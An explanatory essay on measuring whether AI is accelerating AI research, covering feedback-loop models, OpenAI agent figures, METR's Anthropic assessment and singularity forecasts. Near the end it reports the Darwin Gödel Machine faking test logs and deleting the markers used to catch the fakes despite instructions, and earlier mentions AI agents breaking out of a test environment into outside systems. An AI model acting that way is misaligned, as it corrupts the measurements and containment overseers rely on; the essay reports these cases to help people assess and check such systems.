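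Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share was different but constant, both figures would hold. If it changed over the years, both could be wrong, and they admit that the second could be badly wrong, since they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. The first figure is also less stable than they suggest. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing another way.

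Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage like this doesn't alter Whitfill and Wu's conditions for a runaway. But if AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests, each generation could learn more from the same chips, and the bottleneck would loosen. Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas apparently help only at a large scale, so if a company's supply of chips stopped growing, its algorithms might also improve more slowly.

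The supply of chips may also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), adds an economic loop to the technological one. Better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues include similar loops, in which the proceeds buy more chips and data. They add the strengths of the different loops together. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.4 would each fade alone, but their combined strength exceeds 1. The economic loop is slower, so it is better evidence for an acceleration over many years than for one over a few months.

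Whitfill and Cunningham returned to these bottlenecks in a July 2026 note for the evaluation group METR. They listed shortages of data, chips for training and chips for experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They didn't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Uncertainty about computing also affects the estimates of λ/β. Outsiders measure algorithmic progress by comparing what a model can do with the computing that went into it, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. If those estimates are too high, outsiders have probably underestimated the progress, and the ratio may be higher than they estimate, or lower if the computing estimates are too low.

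Accurate figures for finished models would still leave out most of the computing that goes into AI research, because discovering how to train a model can take far more computing than training the version a company releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other models. Algorithms may have improved so quickly partly because companies could run so many experiments. If so, automated researchers will need more chips to keep up the pace, and a self-improvement loop that involves only software is likely to slow down before one that also produces chips.

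## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The strength of a self-improvement loop depends partly on how much a better model helps to build the next one. Outsiders mostly had to guess at this until 2026, when OpenAI began to publish figures on what its agents do for its researchers, and Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluation group, study its internal data.

Finished tasks are the easiest to count, but a company can finish far more tasks without producing better models any faster. Measurements of the models themselves are more relevant to Good's argument but harder to interpret.

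### What agents finish on their own

OpenAI sorts research tasks by how long they would take a person. In the November edition of *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, which is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long.

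The results vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The last figure matters because Peter McIntyre's company can't find enough experts to build these environments. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for research infrastructure.

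Some of the improvement since March may not come from better agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same if researchers have learned what agents are good at, but it will understate the improvement if they have become more ambitious. The September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. In that earlier data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

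OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In mid-August the research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October it ran 5.7 agent days per researcher per calendar day, about 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. These figures measure what goes into research, and agents can run up costs on useless work. But agents also occupy chips that OpenAI could use for something else, so the company must think they are worth a lot.

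Output per researcher at OpenAI has also risen by one measure, with the number of experiments per active experimenter reaching a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown significantly, so the increase is not all due to agents. Its researchers used to hold office hours to help one another with faulty experiments. Attendance fell at several of these sessions in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because people now take such problems to an agent.

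### Who chooses the experiments

Research involves more than debugging, and Tom Reed doubted whether automated researchers could invent new approaches. OpenAI's evidence on this changed within one autumn. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

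For both models, researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. They were relying on memory, though, and people may well remember their own contributions better than a tool's. Staff also complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, and produced work that needed close review. One pretraining researcher thought their own judgement was still better than the agent's, but wasn't at all sure that would last long.

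A direct test would have to separate this judgement from coding skill. A model and a group of human experts could each design experiments for the same open-ended problems, and the same coding agent could run them all. Whichever side made more progress with the same amount of computing would be the better researcher.

If chips for experiments are the scarce input, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, a model that won such a contest could partly make up for the shortage. Somebody would still have to choose the problems, and deciding which one deserves a laboratory's largest training run takes a different skill from winning the contest.

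### What researchers believe they gain

People who use AI can badly misjudge how much it helps them. In a 2025 experiment, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19 per cent.

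Those tools are long obsolete, and we can infer almost nothing from the slowdown about the agents of late 2026. Still, the developers misjudged their time despite being experts in their own projects, which is a warning against relying on such estimates.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models. The new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that AI had begun to speed developers up, but the method had become unreliable because some developers and some tasks had dropped out. If developers refuse to do certain work without AI, the comparison loses the tasks where AI helps most, and the trial will underestimate the gain.

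Counting output has the opposite fault of overstating the gain. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. It called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity, not quality. Some of METR's *Notes* help bound the true gain. In one from July, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. An earlier note found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests.

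Anthropic also surveyed its staff for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in May and thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in the autumn, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had said about six times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Many came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

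### How a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

Even if every one of those answers were accurate, the company would probably not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 55 per cent of the work needed to produce a better model runs 12 times faster with AI and the other 45 per cent runs at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

45 + 55/12 ≈ 50 days

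so the whole runs about twice as fast. Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law. Nobody has measured the 55 per cent, and the figure is here only to show that a large gain for individuals and a modest gain for the company can both be real.

Spreading AI to more of the work would now speed up the project more than making AI faster at the work it already does. If AI did the same 55 per cent of the work instantly, the project would still take 45 days, only 2.2 times as fast as at the start. If AI stayed at a twelvefold gain but spread to 80 per cent of the work, the project would take about 27 days, 3.75 times as fast. OpenAI's September report makes the corresponding point about its own laboratory, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck as automation proceeds. The low success rates on training environments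 and on code for running models may therefore matter more for the coming year than the high rates on other tasks.

OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing. If we take the first answer at face value, 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, a gain of 67 per cent. The second answer makes the agents worth about 43 per cent more computing. People may answer these questions carelessly too, and a team can perhaps manage for three months with a shortage that would ruin it over three years. Still, it is harder to exaggerate when choosing between two valuable things than when estimating how many times more productive you are, and both answers imply gains far below twelvefold.

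### Whether the models are improving faster

If AI really speeds up AI research, the models should be improving faster. Epoch AI looked for this in April 2026. It used four measures of capability: its own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; the length of task that a model can complete half the time, as measured by METR; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers tested eight curves on each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The test went like this:

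1. Fit each curve to the early data only.
2. Use it to predict the scores of the next six months, and record the error.
3. Add one more observation and repeat.
4. Prefer the curve with the smallest average error.

This test is stricter than fitting a curve to all the points, because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On each of the three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained for, though WeirdML also had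 only a year of data from before the reasoning models.

A pair of straight lines describes one change of pace followed by steady progress, not a runaway, and people had come up with the change. El Louadi could fairly cite it in support of his view. However, several curves that keep accelerating fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data didn't rule them out. A straight line can also hide a lot of growth. Epoch AI plotted METR's task lengths as logarithms, so steady progress on that chart means that task lengths grow exponentially.

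Anthropic publishes results on its own version of the index, but the estimated acceleration depends heavily on where one places the bend in the trend line. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, if the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, the growth rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, slightly less than double. If it is at the next model, Opus 4.6, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points, more than fourfold. The larger increase depends mainly on a jump of about eight points in two months to Claude Mythos Preview, and over such a short period one good model can look like a sharp acceleration.

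### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It also saw results from Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. These results added several points to the line after the bend.

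METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because returns diminish and progress had depended so much on growing amounts of computing. Its staff still disagreed after seeing the evidence. Most of those on the project came to believe that progress was about twice as fast, but said they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

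Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points on its index correspond to about one doubling of the length of task a model can complete. If that also holds for Anthropic's version, progress of 15.5 points a year would multiply the length about ninefold in a year, and progress at twice that rate would multiply it more than seventyfold.

The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It also noted that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

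OpenAI's own tracking also seems closer to the lower figure. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 per cent more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two versions are not identical, but the evidence does not support claims of a doubling for the whole industry.

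The index consists of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, the kind on which developers can train their models most effectively. Many of the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. However, METR notes that the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice, and that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

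Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which an economist would need to estimate λ and β. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

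So readers have to trust METR on much of this, which makes any conflicts of interest relevant. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A check of how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and capabilities was also planned, but Anthropic cancelled it before METR had reached a conclusion.

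It is hard to see a consistent bias in this evidence. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to look fast, but its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, which gave it a reason to look careful. METR also contradicted Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

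Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He takes the report as a sign that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. He is also right that the redactions could count for or against the argument, since METR may have a stronger case than it was free to publish.

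### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress at a company that uses a lot of AI might speed up for other reasons. METR was confident that it could rule out one, a faster increase in training compute, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

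On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times that rate. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, AI adds 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is 3, AI adds 1.6 times. AI's plausible contribution therefore varies almost sevenfold, even if the 80 per cent share is correct. That share is a judgement based on interviews, surveys and internal records, and it can't be checked against a version of Anthropic that did the same research without AI.

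METR also found that AI was helping mostly by assisting people. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. In the loop that METR measured, human researchers still correct the model's work and decide what to do with it.

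### Naam's estimate and the later figures

Ramez Naam concluded from the evidence in September that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expected very rapid progress, and he admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

Part of Naam's case was that agents do worse in real research than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data for January to July, agents completed 86 per cent of tasks of under 15 minutes without help. Naam estimated that they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Benchmark results implied that a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. The scenario *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours by July 2026, or 44 times as long. Naam acknowledged that the tasks are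 not the same. METR's finding about rejected code changes is one likely reason for the gap, since a colleague may reject code that passes a benchmark's tests.

The gap matters because a machine that did research alone would have to complete many tasks in a row. If each of ten successive tasks has a 46 per cent chance of success and nobody repairs the failures, the chance of completing all ten is about 1 in 2,400. At 95 per cent per task, it is 60 per cent. The real chances should be better, because an agent can retry the failures it notices. But it can't retry those it misses, and OpenAI's researchers say that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

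OpenAI's October figures, which came too late for Naam to use, show that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so his figure of 15 minutes is probably out of date. They also support part of his argument, because the success rate of 46 per cent is still far from 80, and the tasks agents can do dependably must be much shorter than four hours.

METR's result is more direct evidence of the loop's strength. Naam estimates that strength at between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is enough for the loop to sustain itself. At 0.2, every improvement of ten points leads to a further two, those two lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. In the long run, this loop would make progress only about 25 per cent faster. Doubling the pace by feedback alone would require a strength of 0.5, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20.

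This doesn't prove Naam wrong, because the calculation assumes that the loop has had time to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI have both just suddenly adopted agents, which can raise the pace once even if the feedback is weak. A law firm that gives everyone a computer for the first time will speed up a great deal, but it won't keep getting faster every year because of the computers. Some of METR's twofold acceleration may be a one-time gain like this. Still, a loop as weak as Naam estimated is harder to believe after November than it was in September.

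METR found no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data would halt progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study and said it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

### What each side can infer

A self-improvement loop has now been measured at Anthropic, where AI helps to build better AI. The effect on the models is probably large, and more computing doesn't explain it. Critics who say that better engineering is no evidence for such a loop have to address this result, though they can still say, with METR's support, that people remain part of the loop. El Louadi looked for a sustained, open-ended and autonomous process and found none, and nothing published by the end of 2026 shows one either.

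A single doubling of the pace of research isn't enough to show that a runaway will follow. Suppose one generation of models doubles the pace compared with having no AI, and the next three raise it to 3, 3.5 and 3.75 times the original. If the gains keep halving, the pace will never reach 4 times the original. Now suppose the next three generations raise it to 4, 8 and 16 times instead. METR's assessment would look the same in both cases, because both begin with the same doubling. To distinguish them, someone would have to repeat the assessment for several successive generations and work out each time how much of the gain came from the previous model and how much from extra chips and staff. Anthropic may already have some of those numbers for its unreleased models, but it redacted the intermediate measurements.

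## How to tell engineering progress from a singularity

Months before METR published its assessment, two heads of AI companies had declared that the singularity was already here. Elon Musk had been saying so since January 2026, and Sam Altman agreed on a podcast in July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, placing humanity "at the foothills of the singularity" at the end of a product presentation in May. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

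Many of the replies were scornful. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, called talk of the singularity "made up". TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) reports his view that people who speculate about it often want to seem intellectually superior. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in September he described the recent alarm about AI and hacking as a sales technique used by security companies with products to launch. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia would lose sales if frightened governments restricted AI.

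Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, looked at the evidence instead. Musk had cited solved mathematical problems and AI agents that broke into outside systems. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Crowcroft blamed the Hugging Face break-in on "incompetence on both sides", because OpenAI hadn't sealed off its test environment, a routine job for network engineers. He accepted that AI was slowly starting to do most of the work of improving AI, but he thought people had been using tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. That is true, but such a loop can be weak or strong, depending on how much each round of tools improves the next, and people used stone tools to make stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years with little change in the tools.

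### One word, several meanings

DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026) that he takes "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". Riemer and Peter insisted on a University of Sydney website that the word has a precise meaning, which is that machine intelligence exceeds ours and keeps improving itself. They credited this definition to Vinge, but his own list of routes to the singularity included biologically improved human brains, so his version is looser than theirs. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would also require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Marcus considered several definitions and concluded that AI met none of them.

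| What "singularity" means | Who uses or discusses this meaning | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The present era | Hassabis | Yes, by definition |
| Machines begin to speed up their own development | Axios | Yes, at Anthropic, if METR is right |
| Technology grows beyond human control | Marcus | No, people can still switch the systems off |
| AI sets its own goals and sustains itself | Jackson | No |
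| Machines far surpass people at every intellectual activity | Marcus, following Good | No |
| People merge with computers and become much more intelligent | Kurzweil | No |

Altman and Marcus could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. They do disagree on some facts, such as how useful current AI is to employers, but a better definition of the singularity would resolve much of their disagreement.

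### Naam's five types

Naam sorts AI self-improvement into five types, which makes it easier to say which kind has happened. In Type 1, AI raises productivity, for example by helping a researcher write code. In Types 2 to 4, AI works with increasing autonomy, but returns still diminish. Type 5 is a runaway, in which returns accelerate until the machines are superintelligent.

In September he saw real progress on the first two types, since AI was helping the companies' researchers and powerful models could train and improve smaller ones. He had seen no clear evidence of Type 3, though the Chinese company Alibaba had just made some strong claims, and certainly none of Type 4. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but he doubts that this will become runaway self-improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

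His scale separates autonomy from acceleration. A laboratory with no human staff would be completely autonomous, but its progress would still fade if each improvement were half the size of the last. Progress could also start to run away while people were still doing a good deal of the work, so it is a little misleading to put runaway progress at the top of a scale of autonomy. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a λ/β ratio of 2.5 passes the threshold of 1 even if a better model raises research effort only half as much as it would under full automation, because 2.5 × 0.5 is 1.25.

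In late 2026, people were still taking part in AI research and development. Naam cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completed none entirely by itself. A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that they check whether the result is any good. If the AI can't do the checking, he argued, an open-ended loop of improvement may stop after a single round.

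### Progress in the laboratory and in the economy

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead separate the invention of new AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the slower work of getting people and institutions to use those products well. Electric motors are a standard example of this delay. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor, and they took decades to redesign their buildings and working practices around electricity.

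Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control. They also made testable predictions, for instance that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

Their account fits the rehiring that Marcus describes, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly take people back. But slow adoption in offices and hospitals is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. Axios points out that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to change daily life. The loop Good described only requires the company that builds the models to adopt them, and such a company adopts new tools very quickly, as OpenAI's researchers did with agents.

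Investors' expectations offer an earlier sign of economic change than adoption does. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. The economist Basil Halperin's rule of thumb, reported by Fortune (2026), is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If Altman and Amodei are right to talk of growth of 5 or 10 per cent or more, real rates should be near 10 per cent. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Fortune judged "nowhere near a singularity", and Halperin attributes some of that rise to technology companies' borrowing and spending on data centres.

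This is a good test of what investors believe, since they lose money if they are wrong. It is a weaker test of what will happen, because rates could be low just before an explosion that most investors didn't expect.

### A threshold that a company could measure

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test that a company could run on its own records. It works roughly like this:

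1. Choose a set of benchmarks, fix the test conditions in advance, and combine the results into one measure of capability, *I*.
2. Record *I* over time, together with electrical power, bandwidth, data and computing.
3. Calculate *p*, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent.
4. Repeat the calculation with a separate set of benchmarks and check that the two answers agree.

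This *p* is the same returns parameter as *r*, measured from data. The threshold for a finite-time singularity is again 1, provided the supply of outside resources doesn't itself explode. Jafari and colleagues also split *p* into a part from better algorithms and parts from the extra computing, data and energy that better AI attracts. A company could use this split to see whether its feedback came from better software or from spending on more resources.

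They add limits from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. If each erased bit can add only a limited amount to capability, the data centre's power supply limits how fast capability can improve.

The proof that a limit on power rules out a singularity also assumes that the improvement from each unit of computing does not grow too quickly as the AI gets better. A software explosion would violate this assumption, because better algorithms would get more and more out of the same chips. The limit therefore rules out a singularity only if the software loop is already too weak to produce one.

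A worse problem is that the measure of capability can't go to infinity, however powerful the machine becomes. Jafari and colleagues measure how far a model's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum, on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are now twice the minimum, capability can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. El Louadi's exam scores also had an upper limit.

The result also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a company's index rises from 100 to 150 while its speed of improvement doubles. Then *p* is about 1.7, a clear warning of a runaway. If the company subtracts 90 from every score, the index rises from 10 to 60 and *p* is only about 0.4, although the models are the same. Jafari and colleagues state that such a change of scale does not affect *p*, but that is true only in the limit of very large *I*, not for the scores a company would have to work with.

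The idea can work if we measure something with a natural zero, such as the amount of computing a company needs to reach a fixed score. In a software runaway, that amount would halve repeatedly, each time faster than the last, while the company's chips and staff stayed the same. One quick halving would be weak evidence, but five in a row would be hard to explain otherwise. Because a company can't freeze its budget for an experiment, it would have to estimate how much of each gain came from extra chips.

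The AI must not be able to tamper with whatever the company measures. Fortune (2025) describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrote its own tools, faked test logs. When the researchers tried to train it to stop, some versions removed the markers used to detect the fakes, despite instructions not to. The researchers noticed only because the system could not alter their record of every code change. A company that looked only at the score would have recorded the tampering as self-improvement.

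### Predictions that can fail

A forecast is testable if it specifies an event, a date and a way to tell whether the event has happened. Several forecasts about the singularity come close to meeting these conditions.

| Forecast | When it can fail | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: by July 2026, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours | July 2026 | Probably missed by a couple of months |
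| AI Futures Project: an AI that can take over AI research probably arrives in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Kurzweil: AI can do everything any human being can do by 2029 | End of 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis: human-level AI could arrive within four years, or sooner | May 2030 | Open |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | End of 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI by 2045 | End of 2045 | Open |

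Whether *AI 2027* looks "on track" or "refuted" depends on the measure used. Naam applied Epoch AI's rule of thumb to general benchmark scores and estimated that AI reached tasks of about 11 hours with GPT-6 Astra in September. By that measure, the forecast was about two months early. In OpenAI's records of its own research, agents were reliable only on much shorter tasks, so by that measure the forecast was far too optimistic.

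Kurzweil's record shows why how a forecast is judged matters as much as its date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, while some independent estimates were much lower. His forecast for 2029 is clear enough to check, since one task that people can do and AI can't would refute it, but his forecast that intelligence will grow a billionfold by 2045 is not, because nobody has a unit for measuring such growth.

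Hassabis told Axios that human-level AI "could" arrive in four years (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), so his date is a possibility rather than a firm prediction.

Forecasters who give probabilities can be scored even though no single outcome refutes them. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts after reading METR's report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, everyone in the group thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development down. Their estimates of the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. A common scoring method squares the error. If no such AI arrives by then, the forecaster who said 65 per cent gets a penalty of 0.42 and the one who said 35 per cent gets 0.12. If it does arrive, the penalties are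 reversed.

These forecasters also revise their estimates when the evidence changes, which counts against the charge of fideism. Eli Lifland's middle estimate for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR reported at only about 4 per cent. But Lifland's estimate shifted by three years after one report, with much of the best evidence redacted and estimates that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which suggests that he had little evidence for the earlier date. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' own statements should have changed people's forecasts months before. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below one-half, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

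Like Chalmers's argument, the November forecasts have an escape clause, since a deliberate slowdown would excuse a miss. Their clause is much narrower than Chalmers's because anyone can see whether governments or companies have imposed a pause, while people could argue forever about whether some unnamed defeater had got in the way.

Other statements about the singularity can't be proved wrong. If the word means "the era that we're in", then the claim that we are in the singularity is true by definition. Hassabis also said, at an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), that in ten years people will realise they were standing in the foothills now. Someone in 2036 will surely feel that way, whatever has happened by then. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, so either a dramatic year or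 a quiet one would confirm it.

In remarks quoted by The Week, Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a large black hole. A traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, and everything still seems the same. Bostrom may be right that people wouldn't notice the moment. If so, the absence of a visible break isn't evidence for or against the singularity.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, explained to Live Science why the feeling of being at a turning point is weak evidence of one. If capability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the previous years combined. Growth therefore looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on the curve.

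### What would change a critic's mind

Critics can also make unfalsifiable claims, such as by dismissing every advance as hype or just another tool. Marcus avoided this by making a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, for which they agreed on ten tasks that AI should be able to do if it were as good as the best people. The tasks include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By Marcus's count this summer, AI could do at most two of them.

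That count came before October's wave of mathematical proofs, so the item on discoveries looks different now, at least if mathematics counts as science. The larger problem is that the bet tests whether AI matches people across a broad range of tasks. An AI that wrote dreadful screenplays could still be very good at designing its successor, so Marcus could win his bet during an intelligence explosion.

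Machines can now do some things that critics said they couldn't, including two that Bringsjord and colleagues pointed to in 2012: conversing like a toddler and writing a program that a novice could write. Critics can fairly set a harder test afterwards, because they may learn that a test was poor only when a machine passes it. Seth, for example, calls the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, a test of human gullibility. But if critics treated the failures as evidence, they should treat a pass as some evidence too.

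Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, often asking what evidence would change their minds. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

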